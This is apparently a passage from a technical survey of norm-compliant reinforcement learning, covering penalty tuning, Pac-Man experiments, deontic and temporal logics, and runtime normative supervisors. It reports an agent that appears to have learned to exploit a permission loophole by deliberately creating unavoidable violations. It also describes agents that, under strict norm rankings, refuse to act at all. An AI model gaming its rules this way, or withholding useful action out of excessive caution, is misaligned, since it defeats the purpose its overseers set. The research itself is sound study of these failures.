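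### Why the more important norm can have the smaller penalty

Neufeld and colleagues tested the method on a map where every route to the market crosses one dangerous area, and the most profitable route also crosses a second. They ranked reaching the market before sunset above staying out of danger. The trained merchant crossed the unavoidable area, went around the second and arrived in time. Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), a plain-language account of the work, explains that she breaks the ban on entering dangerous areas once because she would otherwise be stuck at the start of the map.

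The algorithm set the penalty for missing the market at 15.5 and the penalty for entering a dangerous area at 57.5, so the more important norm has the smaller penalty. A simplified version of the merchant's choice, with invented earnings and no discounting, shows how this can happen. Let m be the penalty for missing the market and d the penalty for each dangerous area she enters.

| What the merchant does | Earnings | Total after penalties |
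|---|---|---|
| Crosses one area and arrives in time | 40 | 40 − d |
| Crosses both areas and arrives in time | 90 | 90 − 2d |
| Stays near home | 0 | −m |

Under the ranking, the merchant should cross one area. For this to be better than crossing both, d must exceed 50, which is what she would earn by taking the more dangerous route. For it to be better than staying at home, m must exceed d − 40, so if d is just over 50, m need only be just over 10. The penalty for missing the market can be smaller because she already wants to go there to sell her goods. The ban on danger goes against her earnings, so its penalty alone must deter her from the more dangerous route.

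The two penalties also depend on each other. If an engineer decided that danger was more serious than she had thought and raised d to 80 but left m at 11, the journey would be worth −40 and staying at home −11, so the merchant would stay at home and break the more important norm.

Computing them for these two norms took about 2.5 hours on one processor core and up to 256 GB of memory, even though the game is small. The number of candidate policies can grow exponentially with the number of states, and each new norm adds states.

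### The car that never leaves the garage

A strict ranking can also give bad results when outcomes are uncertain. In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues illustrated this with a self-driving car whose top norm is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some risk of a collision, so under a strict ranking the car stays in its garage, where there is no such risk, and ignores its passenger, however small the risk of driving. If a trip is worth 10 points and adds a one-in-a-million chance of a collision, a penalty that enforces the ranking has to exceed 10 million points.

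Their alternative is to score whole policies by a softer rule. For each norm i, let Cᵢ be 1 minus the average number of violations divided by the largest possible number, so that Cᵢ is 1 when the agent never violates the norm. The score of a policy is

average reward / highest possible reward + Σ b^w(i) · Cᵢ, summed over the norms,

where w(i) is the norm's place in the ranking, counted from the bottom, and b is a number of at least 1. Two norms can share a place. With b = 1, all norms count equally, and as b grows the rule approaches a strict ranking.

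The parameter b sets how much compliance with a lower norm can make up for less compliance with a higher one. Suppose policy A has 0.02 less compliance with a norm than policy B, but 0.30 more with the norm one place below. Leaving rewards aside, A scores better if b is less than 0.30/0.02 = 15. By the same reasoning, a car with a one-in-a-million risk of collision would leave the garage unless b were around a million.

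With b = 10, this is close to the scheme with weights of 100, 10 and 1. Those weights reproduce a strict ranking when violations come in whole numbers. Expected violations can differ by a tiny fraction, and such a small increase at the highest priority no longer outweighs all violations at lower priorities.

The agent learns from penalties as before, without access to the score, while a search program looks for penalties that produce a high-scoring policy. For each set of norms, Neufeld and colleagues tried 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000, trained five policies with each, and scored them with b = 10. This does not require a list of all possible policies, but it takes a lot of computing time. Training one policy for 20 million steps takes about five hours on one core, so a search with training runs of that length takes about 2,500 core-hours. As a check, they ran the same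 kind of search on the Merchant game. It found different penalties from the linear program, but the merchant learned the same policy.

### Pac-Man with conflicting norms

Neufeld and colleagues tested this in a small version of the arcade game Pac-Man. Pac-Man earns 10 points for each of 55 food pellets and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses a point per step. Two ghosts move at random, and he loses 500 points if one catches him. After eating one of two power pellets, he can briefly eat the ghosts for 200 points each. The highest possible score is 1,795, or 995 if he eats no ghosts.

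The six sets of norms combine a ban, a permission, a deadline and a contrary-to-duty obligation:

| Name | Norms |
|---|---|
| Vegan | Eat no ghosts |
| Vegetarian | Eat no ghosts, except that blue ones are permitted |
| Hungry | Eat a ghost before the score reaches 100 |
| HungryVegan | Eat a ghost before the score reaches 100; eat no ghosts |
| HungryVegetarian | As HungryVegan, except that blue ghosts are permitted |
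| HungryPenaltyVegan | As HungryVegan, and stop for one turn after eating a ghost |

In HungryVegan, the duty to eat a ghost early ranks above the ban, so the best Pac-Man can do is to eat exactly one.

Some agents learned with deep Q-networks (DQN) and others with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly in small steps. Each result is an average over 20 separately trained policies, each of which played 10,000 games. The table gives violations per game for agents that received a description of the game's features, such as the ghosts' positions.

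| Norms | Algorithm | Failed to eat a ghost early | Ghosts eaten despite the ban | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | DQN | 0.647 | 3.712 | 84.2% | 1,490 |
| None (baseline) | PPO | 0.727 | 3.644 | 85.2% | 1,498 |
| Vegan | DQN | – | 0.009 | 93.1% | 869 |
| Vegan | PPO | – | 0.005 | 89.2% | 839 |
| HungryVegan | DQN | 0.406 | 0.093 | 18.1% | 44 |
| HungryVegan | PPO | 0.036 | 1.032 | 81.7% | 909 |

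The simple ban works with both algorithms. Violations fall to 0.24% of the baseline with DQN and 0.13% with PPO. The agents also win more games, perhaps because chasing ghosts is risky. Their scores are 621 points lower with DQN and 660 with PPO, but the baseline agents earned over 700 points per game by eating ghosts, which more than accounts for the drop.

When the norms conflict, PPO agents nearly follow the ranking. They fail to eat the early ghost in under 4% of games, about a twentieth of the baseline rate, and eat 1.03 ghosts per game on average. They eat more than one ghost in 5.6% of games. In 1.6% of games, they eat one when it is too late to meet the deadline, which violates both norms.

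The DQN agents fail, missing the early ghost in 40.6% of games and winning only 18.1%. Their low figure for ghosts eaten does not show good compliance with the ban. The two violation rates add up to only about 0.5, so in at least half of the games Pac-Man neither ate a ghost nor reached 100 points without eating one. This is possible only if he never scored 100, either because a ghost caught him or because he stopped collecting food. Such a game would count as perfect if only violations were measured.

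The comparison puts DQN at a slight disadvantage, because Neufeld and colleagues searched for the HungryVegan penalties with PPO and then reused them for DQN. DQN had also done worse in preliminary tests with penalties set by hand. The conflict alone does not explain DQN's failure, because when the agents must also stop for a turn after eating a ghost, DQN misses the early ghost in only 11.9% of games and wins 77.4%, although the same two norms still conflict.

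Permission to eat blue ghosts removes the conflict, since Pac-Man can comply with all the norms by eating a blue ghost early. DQN then fails to eat a ghost early in 17.3% of games and eats 0.21 forbidden ghosts per game. With an alternative set of penalties, these figures fall to 7.8% and 0.05, so the penalty search had not found the best values for DQN. PPO fails to eat a ghost early in only 4.8% of games, but eats 0.40 forbidden ghosts per game. It has trouble telling the ghosts apart, probably because of the features it receives. Under the Vegetarian norms, it eats fewer than half as many blue ghosts as the baseline agents, although it is free to eat them.

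Neufeld and colleagues also varied b for HungryVegetarian. Raising it slightly improved compliance with the duty to eat early, but the agent also ate many more forbidden ghosts. The value b = 10 is hard to interpret because the score divides each norm's violations by their maximum. A game has at most one missed deadline but two forbidden ghosts, so missing the deadline counts as much as eating 20 forbidden ghosts, not 10.

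Some agents learned with DQN from images of the screen and the states of the norms' automata. They almost never broke the simple ban, with 0.0009 violations per game. Under the Vegetarian norms, they ate 0.10 forbidden ghosts per game, about twice as many as the agents with features, because frightened ghosts turn pale and their colours are hard to distinguish. Under the Hungry norm, they missed the early ghost in 13.9% of games and won only 65.2%, although the best training run missed it in 7.4% and won 85.8%.

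None of the image-based agents learned to play well when the norms conflicted. The penalty for eating a ghost comes at once, while the penalty for not eating one early comes only when the score reaches 100, long after the chance has passed. The agents failed to learn that accepting the immediate penalty would avoid the later one.

Neufeld and colleagues compare their results with two methods that use a logic-based planner to correct an agent's decisions. Those methods need an abstract model of the game and handle only maintenance obligations, so the comparison covers only the Vegan and Vegetarian norms.

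| Method | Vegan: violations | Vegan: score | Vegetarian: violations | Vegetarian: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraining bolt with PPO | 0.005 | 839 | 0.024 | 963 |
| Restraining bolt with DQN | 0.009 | 869 | 0.053 | 1,214 |
| OFTEN-DEEPRL | 0.06 | 825 | 0.03 | 1,139 |
| Policy fixes | 0.19 | 793 | 0.05 | 900 |

The restraining bolt is clearly better for the simple ban. With the permission, the results are mixed. PPO has the fewest violations but a lower score than OFTEN-DEEPRL, while DQN has the highest score but slightly more violations than either planner. The restraining bolt also used more practice games, though each training step was faster.

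All these agents receive correct labels without having to detect anything themselves. A system that had to recognise an eaten ghost or a red light from a camera would sometimes penalise the agent when no violation had occurred and sometimes miss a violation. Neufeld and colleagues expect that such errors would slow learning and produce worse policies. The experiments also involve at most three norms at a time. Neufeld and colleagues plan to try larger sets, such as those for driving, and expect the search for penalties to handle them, perhaps with a modest increase in the number of trials.

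### Suspending and restoring norms

The Pac-Man agents learn one estimate of their total reward, which mixes the points with all the penalties. If a norm changes, they have to train again. The ordered restraining bolt of 2025 avoids some of this retraining because it learns a separate value function for each norm, which estimates the violations that will follow each action. Write Q(s, a) for the estimated reward from the main task, Qᵢ(s, a) for minus the expected violations of norm i, and rᵢ for its penalty. At step t, the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

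Q(s, a) + Σ rᵢ · fᵢ(t) · Qᵢ(s, a), summed over the norms,

where fᵢ(t) is 1 if norm i is in force and 0 if it is not. To suspend a norm, the engineer sets its f to 0, and to restore it she sets f back to 1. She may have to solve the linear program again, but not repeat the costly search for candidate policies.

Neufeld and colleagues tested this with the ban on cutting wood and a permission to cut wood when the merchant has none. The permission takes effect after 15 steps. The ban carries a penalty of 88.1, which the permission cancels with an equal reward. The merchant passes the first tree without cutting it, cuts another that she reaches after the permission takes effect, and leaves the remaining trees alone.

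The method has limits that this example does not test. The value functions describe what will happen if the merchant keeps following the policy she learned with the original norms. Suppose the ban on danger lapses, and a rich seam of ore lies three dangerous cells away. Her estimate for entering the first cell is based on leaving danger as soon as she can, so it leaves out the ore. Choosing actions by the new formula cannot make her do worse than her old policy under a permanent change, but she may miss the best new policy. She also cannot plan for a change she knows is coming, because the formula uses only the norms in force at the present step. At step 14, for example, she has no reason to wait beside a tree for the permission to begin. An engineer can switch on only norms that the agent has already learned, because a new norm needs a new automaton and more training.

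A system that reasons with rules can take on a new norm as soon as someone states it. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, describe a dialogue agent, SocialBot, that learns from users what it may tell others about them. By default it shares nothing. When a user's statements conflict, it compares their order and their scope:

- A permission makes an exception to an earlier ban that covers it. After "Do not share my medical records", a user can add "You may tell my husband what prescriptions I'm taking".
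- A ban cancels an earlier permission that it covers. If the user later repeats that nobody may see her medical records, her husband loses his access.
- A ban that is narrower than a permission, or only partly overlaps with it, prevails wherever both apply, whichever came first.

A new statement can therefore lift a restriction, which a new formula in an LTL specification cannot do. This doesn't require retraining the agent or choosing a penalty. Olson and colleagues prove that the rules never make the same act both permissible and impermissible in the same context.

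Olson and colleagues tested SocialBot on 1,536 artificial dialogues that covered every type of conflict, and it answered all of them correctly. In one, Plato says "Do not share my preferences about drinks with Socrates" and then "You may share my preferences about juice". When Socrates asks what Plato likes, SocialBot declines to say. Since Olson and colleagues wrote the correct answers themselves, the result shows that the program applies their rules, but not that the rules match what people mean when they speak this way. For example, Plato might well have intended the remark about juice as an exception.

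SocialBot also has an easier task than the merchant. It can always comply by keeping quiet, and it treats "you must tell my children" only as permission to tell them if they ask. It handles one user's wishes at a time, so it cannot decide what to do when one person demands information that another has forbidden it to share.

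## Logics that combine time with obligation

LTL can state a deadline but not a permission. Defeasible deontic logic, the rule language that Neufeld and colleagues use, can state permissions and exceptions but has no operators for time. Some researchers have tried to build a single logic that covers both time and norms, which can make automated reasoning much harder. Others handle norms in a separate program that advises or trains the agent.

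### Two limits of LTL as a language of time

Suppose the forest authority requires a watchman to climb the fire tower every second day, starting on day 0, and leaves him free on the days between. An obvious attempt in LTL is

climb ∧ G(climb → XX climb).

But if the watchman also climbs on day 1 out of curiosity, this formula requires him to climb on every odd day after that, which the authority never asked for. Pierre Wolper proved in 1983 that no LTL formula that refers only to climbing can express the rule.

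Linear dynamic logic removes this limit by adding regular expressions, which are patterns for stretches of a trace. The formula [ρ]φ means that φ is true after every stretch that fits the pattern ρ, and ⟨ρ⟩φ means that φ is true after at least one. The watchman's rule becomes

[(true; true)*] climb.

Here "true" matches any single step, the semicolon joins two steps, and the star allows any number of repetitions, including none. So the formula requires him to climb after 0, 2, 4 and so on steps, and does not restrict what he does on the other days. The LTL operators are special cases, since Gφ is [true*]φ and Fφ is ⟨true*⟩φ.

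The extra expressive power requires little extra computation. Deciding whether some trace satisfies a formula is PSPACE-complete in both logics, which means roughly that the memory needed grows only polynomially with the formula's length. The automata are also no larger in the worst case, so shields and restraining bolts work as before, and the original restraining bolts of De Giacomo and colleagues already accept such formulas. An engineer can also keep using LTL if a calendar supplies the label even_day, because the rule is then just G(even_day → climb).

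The second limit is harder to overcome, because an LTL formula describes one trace at a time and so cannot express that an option is open to the agent. Branching-time logics can, because they describe a tree of possible futures. The best known is computation tree logic (CTL), which puts A ("on all paths") or E ("on some path") in front of each temporal operator. EF at_market means the merchant can reach the market, and AG EF at_home means that wherever she goes, she will still be able to get home.

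No LTL formula is equivalent to AG EF at_home. A model satisfies an LTL formula if all its traces do, so deleting a road from the model, which only removes traces, can never make a true LTL formula false. But deleting the only road home makes AG EF at_home false. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge state the general pattern in *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance*. If negation applies only to basic facts, formulas built only with A stay true when transitions are removed, and formulas built only with E stay true when transitions are added.

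Checking a CTL formula against a given model takes polynomial time. But CTL describes what can happen, whether or not it is allowed, so the formula EF felling ("felling can eventually happen") is true in any forest where someone has an axe.

### Keeping only the legal paths

Thomas Ågotnes and others closed this gap in 2007 with normative temporal logic. They represent a normative system as a set η of forbidden transitions, which are steps from one state to another that the norms rule out. The operators Oη and Pη then replace A and E:

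- OηGφ means that φ is always true on every path that contains no forbidden step.
- PηFφ means that φ is eventually true on at least one such path.

If the merchant has no wood and stands in front of a tree, and the only forbidden steps are those in which someone who already has wood fells a tree, then PηF felling is true even if she walks on and never fells anything. This meets Governatori's objection that "permitted" should not mean "will eventually happen". The logic can also distinguish two countries with different laws when the merchant does the same things in both, because the law is part of the model and not of the trace. If η is empty, Oη and Pη are A and E.

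Pη expresses only weak permission, since a path is legal whenever nothing forbids its steps. Oη, by contrast, is too broad. The sun sets on every legal path in the merchant's world, so OηF sundown is true and sunset counts as obligatory.

The logic can handle some duties that arise from violations. If every step from the state "book overdue" is forbidden except paying the fine, then OηX fine_paid is true in that state. The logic cannot express that a gentle murder is less bad than a brutal one, because both steps are forbidden and η does not rank them. The definition of a normative system rules out conflicts by requiring every state to have at least one legal step out of it. If one norm forbids the merchant to leave home through the dangerous area and another forbids her to stay, the two together do not form a normative system.

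The 2009 work on robustness by Ågotnes and colleagues uses the same models to ask who has to comply for a norm to achieve its purpose. In their example, four people at a conference share one printer, two scanners and three computers:

| Person | Needs at the same time |
|---|---|
| a | Printer and computer |
| b | Printer and scanner |
| c | Scanner and computer |
| d | Scanner |

The norm requires anyone who holds everything they need to release it all on their next turn, so that everyone gets what they need again and again. If either a or b ignores the norm, that agent can keep the printer forever and the other never gets it. But compliance by a and b is not enough, because c and d could each keep a scanner. The norm works if a, b and at least one of c and d comply. In general, deciding whether compliance by a given group is sufficient is co-NP-complete, so no fast method is likely to exist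 for large systems.

### Rules with dates

Temporal defeasible logic starts from the other side. It takes rules that exceptions can override and attaches a time to each fact and each obligation. Governatori and others used a version of it in 2007 to analyse deadlines, including the customer who must pay within 30 days of receiving an invoice. In simplified notation, three rules cover the case:

1. If an invoice arrives on day t, then normally the customer has an obligation to pay on day t and every later day.
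2. If she pays on some day, rule 1 yields no obligation for the days after it.
3. If an invoice arrived on day t and she still has an obligation to pay on day t + 31, she has violated the deadline.

A customer who receives the invoice on day 0 and pays on day 12 is under the obligation from day 0 to day 12 and violates nothing. If she pays on day 40, rule 3 records a violation on day 31, but the obligation remains in force until she pays. For a wedding cake that arrives after the wedding, a further rule would end the obligation at the deadline. The formula F(q ∧ (¬p U d)) could not express this difference between the invoice and the cake.

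An exception is also a separate rule. If cancelling the order ends the duty to pay, a drafter adds "if she cancels, rule 1 yields no obligation for later days" and leaves the other rules unchanged.

The weakness of the approach is that it reasons about particular points or intervals and has no operators such as "until" and "eventually". Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues (2025) report in *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic* that nobody has yet implemented a theorem prover for it either.

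### DeoTEL and the repeater

Soldà and colleagues propose DeoTEL, a system that combines LTL's operators with obligation and prohibition in answer set programming. In this form of logic programming, a solver searches for sets of facts that satisfy all the rules and contain only what the rules support.

DeoTEL uses the two kinds of negation in answer set programming to distinguish strong permission from weak permission. If F stands for "forbidden" here, ∼F(park) means that there is positive evidence against a ban on parking, which is a strong permission. ¬F(park) means only that there is no evidence of a ban, which is a weak permission. A defeasible obligation to do p can then take the form "p is obligatory unless there is an explicit permission not to do p".

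When representing lasting obligations, Soldà and colleagues avoid putting a temporal formula inside the obligation operator. In many logics, someone who ought to pay by January also ought to pay by February and by every later date, because paying by January implies paying by those dates. One payment would then fulfil countless obligations that nobody stated, and a program could not count violations sensibly.

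They instead introduce a special fact called a repeater, which carries a formula α and a list of stopping conditions. Two rules govern it:

- Whenever the repeater is true, α is true.
- If the repeater is true and no stopping condition holds, the repeater is also true at the next moment, unless another rule cancels it.

A maintenance obligation to do p until d is a repeater that repeats "p is obligatory" and stops at d. For an achievement obligation, the repeater repeats "if p or d is true now, p is obligatory" and stops as soon as p or d is true. The obligation therefore appears exactly once, either on the day the person fulfils it or on the deadline.

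Their main example is a set of four pandemic rules. Someone who tests positive must stay in quarantine until she tests negative. If she is in quarantine when she tests positive, she must report this before she tests negative. While she is violating her quarantine, she must not report that she is in quarantine. Anyone who violates quarantine must pay a fine by the end of the month. The table shows the case of one person who never reports.

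| Day | What happens | Duty to quarantine | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | She tests positive at home | Fulfilled | Pending |
| 1 | She stays at home | Fulfilled | Pending |
| 2 | She goes out | Violated, so reporting is forbidden today and a fine falls due | Pending |
| 3 | She stays at home | Fulfilled | Pending |
| 4 | She tests negative at home | Fulfilled | Violated |

The duty to quarantine persists after the violation on day 2. A plain LTL formula for compliance cannot show this, because the violation makes the formula false of the whole trace, whatever happens later. DeoTEL's reporting deadline is slightly looser than the one in the LTL formula for an achievement obligation, since a report on day 4 itself would still count.

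If she is out again on day 4, the second rule obliges her to report and the third forbids it. Standard deontic logic treats this as a contradiction. DeoTEL accepts the trace if it records whether she reports, because the program can then identify which of the two norms she violates. Otherwise, it rejects the trace.

DeoTEL handles gentle murder the same way. When Smith kills, the rules imply both that killing is forbidden and that he ought to kill, since he ought to kill gently and cannot do so without killing. DeoTEL allows both because the killing has already violated the ban. This prevents a contradiction, but the unwelcome obligation to kill remains, and Smith fulfils it under DeoTEL's definition of fulfilment.

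Exceptions work better here than in LTL. Suppose a sick person may leave quarantine during an emergency. A second repeater carries this permission from day to day, and the defeasible version of the quarantine duty yields no obligation while the permission lasts. The repeater for the duty keeps running, so the duty returns when the emergency ends. Neither of the two LTL formulas for a merchant held up by a flood could do this.

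Norms can also lapse. If the lockdown ends, a rule cancels both repeaters. In the published version, if someone tests positive on the day the lockdown ends, one rule starts the repeater and another cancels it, and this contradiction leaves the program with no solution. Adding a condition to the first rule would fix this.

Another design choice affects norms that can be met in more than one way. In many deontic logics, a duty to post a letter implies a duty to post it or burn it, a puzzle known as Ross's paradox. DeoTEL avoids this problem by making "A or B is obligatory" equivalent to "A is obligatory or B is obligatory". But a shop that requires customers to pay by card or in cash does not require either method in particular. If a customer pays in cash, the program has two solutions, one in which she has met her obligation and one in which she has violated an obligation to pay by card. To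 express the shop's rule, the drafter would have to define a new fact, "paid", specify that either method counts as paying, and make "paid" obligatory.

Deciding whether a set of formulas in full DeoTEL has a solution is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Soldà and colleagues therefore identify a smaller language in which no fact depends on later moments and no facts support one another circularly. Reasoning in this language is PSPACE-complete, as in LTL, and they say it still covers all their examples and classical planning problems.

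They prove this by translating the smaller language into LTL. The translation adds labels for "q is obligatory" and "q is forbidden", along with formulas that determine when each label is true, so it does not conflict with the proof that no LTL operator can express obligation. Soldà and colleagues have not yet built the system, though the existing solver telingo could run the translated programs. They also consider only one agent at a time.

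### A supervisor that checks each step

Leaving the norms to a separate program avoids the need for a combined logic. Neufeld and colleagues introduced the normative supervisor in 2021 and tested it at length a year later (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*). It sits between a trained agent's sensors and its policy, and does the following at every step:

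1. It receives the facts about the present state and the list of available actions. In Pac-Man, the facts are the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts and whether each ghost is scared, which means that he can eat it.
2. It translates these facts into defeasible deontic logic and adds the norms, together with any rules about what counts as what that matter in this state.
3. The theorem prover SPINdle derives which actions are obligatory and which are forbidden.
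4. The supervisor removes the forbidden actions, and the agent takes the remaining action with the highest expected reward.
5. If no action remains, the supervisor assumes each action in turn and counts the rules that then apply and the rules that are defeated. It offers the agent the actions with the best balance.

Step 2 matters for the ban on eating ghosts because "eat" is not one of Pac-Man's actions. Under one rule, moving north counts as eating a ghost if a scared ghost could be in the cell to the north after the move. The supervisor generates only the rules that apply at Pac-Man's current position, which keeps the prover's task small.

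The tests used a larger maze than the later experiments with restraining bolts. Here, a "vegetarian" may eat the orange ghost but not the blue one. Each row gives averages over 1,000 games with a policy that had learned to chase scared ghosts.

| Norms | Games won | Score | Blue ghosts eaten | Orange ghosts eaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Vegan | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.023 | 0.02 |
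| Vegetarian | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Vegan, and keep away from power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Vegan, and keep out of the areas around them | 0% | −175 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The vegan norm removed almost all the ghost-eating without reducing the number of wins. The score fell by about 400 points, with about 340 of those lost directly because Pac-Man left ghosts uneaten. Neufeld and colleagues found from the supervisor's logs that nearly all the remaining violations happened when Pac-Man was in a corridor with a scared ghost on each side. The only other case was a dead end with a ghost at the entrance.

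They also tested a duty that arises from a violation, "if you eat a ghost, do it standing still". In a recorded state where every action might lead to eating a ghost, the supervisor now recommended only stopping, because the other actions broke both norms.

In another test, a single violation gave Pac-Man permission to eat ghosts for the rest of the game. He committed 55 violations in 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts, compared with 43 ghosts under the plain vegan norm. Neufeld and colleagues conclude that Pac-Man learned to get into situations where he couldn't avoid eating a ghost, which would be a worrying form of exploitation. However, the rise from at most 43 violations to 55 could easily be due to chance.

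### What the supervisor costs and what it misses

On a laptop, SPINdle took 1.1 milliseconds on average, and at most 97, to compute its conclusions from theories that rarely exceeded 50 rules. Finding the least bad action took 45.6 milliseconds on average. This is fast enough for Pac-Man but may not be for an agent that has to react quickly under a large body of law.

The supervisor's greater weakness is that it checks only one step ahead. It never keeps Pac-Man out of a corridor where two ghosts are about to trap him, because entering the corridor breaks no norm. One remedy is to add a norm against entering such places, but someone has to foresee them, and the last two rows of the table show how poorly this can work. The policy still ranks moves as if Pac-Man will collect the power pellet, so it keeps choosing a direction that the supervisor blocks. Its second choice may be to stop, and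 Pac-Man can then stand still until a ghost catches him.

Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, gives the example of a car that plans a route along a private road it may not enter. The supervisor does not intervene until the car reaches the road, and then makes it turn round. If the street leading there is one-way, the car cannot avoid breaking a rule, although a different route would have broken none.

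### Training with the supervisor

The obvious remedy is to let the agent learn from the supervisor's verdicts. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) introduced norm-guided reinforcement learning, in which the supervisor leaves every action available during training but reports whether the chosen action was forbidden. The agent learns separate estimates of its future reward and its future penalties. It can then choose the most rewarding action among those with the lowest expected penalty. Because the estimates are separate, the size of the penalty doesn't affect which action it chooses.

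A test on a tiny maze with one ghost compared training Pac-Man under a norm with supervising it during play. The norm required Pac-Man to be benevolent. Under further rules, eating the ghost counted as eating a person, which was not benevolent.

| Trained under the norm? | Supervised during play? | Games won | Score | Ghosts eaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Yes | No | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
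| No | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0.000 |
| Yes | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

Supervision alone stopped the violations but made the agent play badly, because the supervisor kept interrupting a plan that depended on eating the ghost. Training alone left one violation in about seven games. Combining the two gave the best results on wins and score. The single violation that remained came from a quirk of the game, when Pac-Man and the ghost reached the power pellet at the same moment.

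In a larger maze with two ghosts, the agent had to approximate its estimates. Giving the norm strict priority failed because Pac-Man stayed at his starting position, where he could not eat a ghost. Using a weighted sum of the two estimates worked better. The agent trained this way ate 0.034 ghosts per game without supervision and 0.021 with it, compared with 0.043 for an ordinary agent under supervision.

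The method also could not handle duties that arise from violations. A merchant under attack in a dangerous area violated the ban on danger whatever she did, so fighting and handing over her goods brought the same penalty. She fought because she lost less by fighting.

In 2024, Neufeld corrected this by counting violations. For each action, the prover lists the obligations that hold and that it cannot show to be met. The agent then chooses in three stages:

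1. It keeps the actions with the fewest expected violating steps from now on.
2. Among those, it keeps the ones that violate the fewest obligations at this step.
3. It takes the one with the highest expected reward.

The pacifist merchant now hands over her goods in the first dangerous area and avoids the second. On another map, avoiding the second area would force her through two more dangerous areas later, so she deliberately enters it and hands over her goods. She then breaks the ban on danger less often overall. A supervisor that looks only one step ahead could never recommend this.

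However, the first stage counts steps that break norms, not individual violations. The agent would therefore prefer one step that breaks five norms to two successive steps that break one norm each. The number of violations matters only as a tie-breaker.

The 2024 paper also eliminates most of the computing time. Before training, a program runs the prover once for every combination of an action and the labels that the norms mention, and stores the number of violations in a table called a normative filter. For the pacifist norms, building the table took about half a second, and training then took 99.5% less time than with the supervisor. The number of combinations doubles with each additional label, as it does when an algorithm translates norms into LTL, so the filter suits small sets of norms.

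Neither the supervisor nor its successors can represent the merchant's deadline, because the defeasible deontic logic they use has no temporal obligations. Neufeld leaves this to future work. An engineer could work around this by running the three-state automaton for the market norm alongside the game and adding the automaton's state as a label. Missing the deadline would then be a violation at a single step, and an agent in training could learn to avoid it. But the temporal reasoning would again come from LTL.

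### Emergency plans and debating stakeholders

The policy fixes of Adam and Eiter (2025) give a component of this kind some foresight without retraining the agent. When a trained policy is about to violate a norm, an answer set program searches for an emergency plan over a limited number of future steps. The plan avoids violations where possible and otherwise minimizes their total penalty. This suits norms introduced after training. However, the planner cannot detect violations beyond its horizon, just as the supervisor cannot detect a violation at the second step. In the Pac-Man comparison, policy fixes also broke the vegan norm far more often than restraining bolts did, so training under a norm still has a clear advantage when the norm is known beforehand.

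The pipeline that Alcaraz calls π-NoCCHIO keeps norm-guided learning but changes who judges. One theorem prover with one set of norms gives way to several "avatars", which are models of the people with a stake in the agent's behaviour, such as its user, its manufacturer and the police. After each action, the judging component examines every norm that the new state appears to break:

1. Each avatar contributes the arguments that it considers relevant to the norm and that the facts support.
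2. The component combines the arguments into a graph that records which argument attacks which.
3. It accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever those arguments attack, and repeats this until nothing changes.
4. If the norm itself survives, the agent has committed a violation and receives −1. Otherwise it receives 0.

Suppose a taxi is speeding. The user's avatar argues that a passenger is badly hurt, which attacks the speed limit. If nobody answers, the speed limit no longer applies and the taxi has done nothing wrong. If the police avatar replies that an ambulance has already reached the passenger, this defeats the user's argument and the speed limit applies again. An exception to an exception is thus another argument, so nobody has to write a condition covering every case in advance.

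When two arguments attack each other, a ranking of the stakeholders determines which one prevails. If the norm is still undecided, the component treats it as defeated, so it does not bind the agent. A designer who worries about rare but serious harms might prefer to treat undecided norms as binding.

The judge assesses only the state the agent has reached, leaving foresight and conflicts between norms to the learning agent. Alcaraz lists formal guarantees among topics for future work.

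The table compares the approaches. "Extra labels" are facts, such as the state of an automaton, that an engineer has to add to the model.

| Approach | Deadlines | Permissions and exceptions | Violations and conflicts | Looking ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear dynamic logic | Yes | Only inside a norm's condition | A trace complies or it does not | With an automaton and a model |
| Computation tree logic | Yes | States what is possible, not what is allowed | No | Covers every possible future |
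| Normative temporal logic | With extra labels | Weak permission only | Later duties, but no ranking and no conflicts | Covers every legal future |
| Temporal defeasible logic | Yes | Yes | Yes, with priorities between rules | Derives duties but does not plan |
| DeoTEL | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the trace settles the facts | Can express planning problems |
| Normative supervisor | With extra labels | Yes | Picks the least bad action | One step |
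| Norm-guided learning with violation counting | With extra labels | Yes | Fewest violating steps, then fewest violations | Learned in training |
| Policy fixes | Maintenance obligations only | Yes | Plan with the lowest cost of violations | Up to a fixed horizon |
| π-NoCCHIO | With extra labels | Yes, through arguments | Left to the learning agent | Learned in training |
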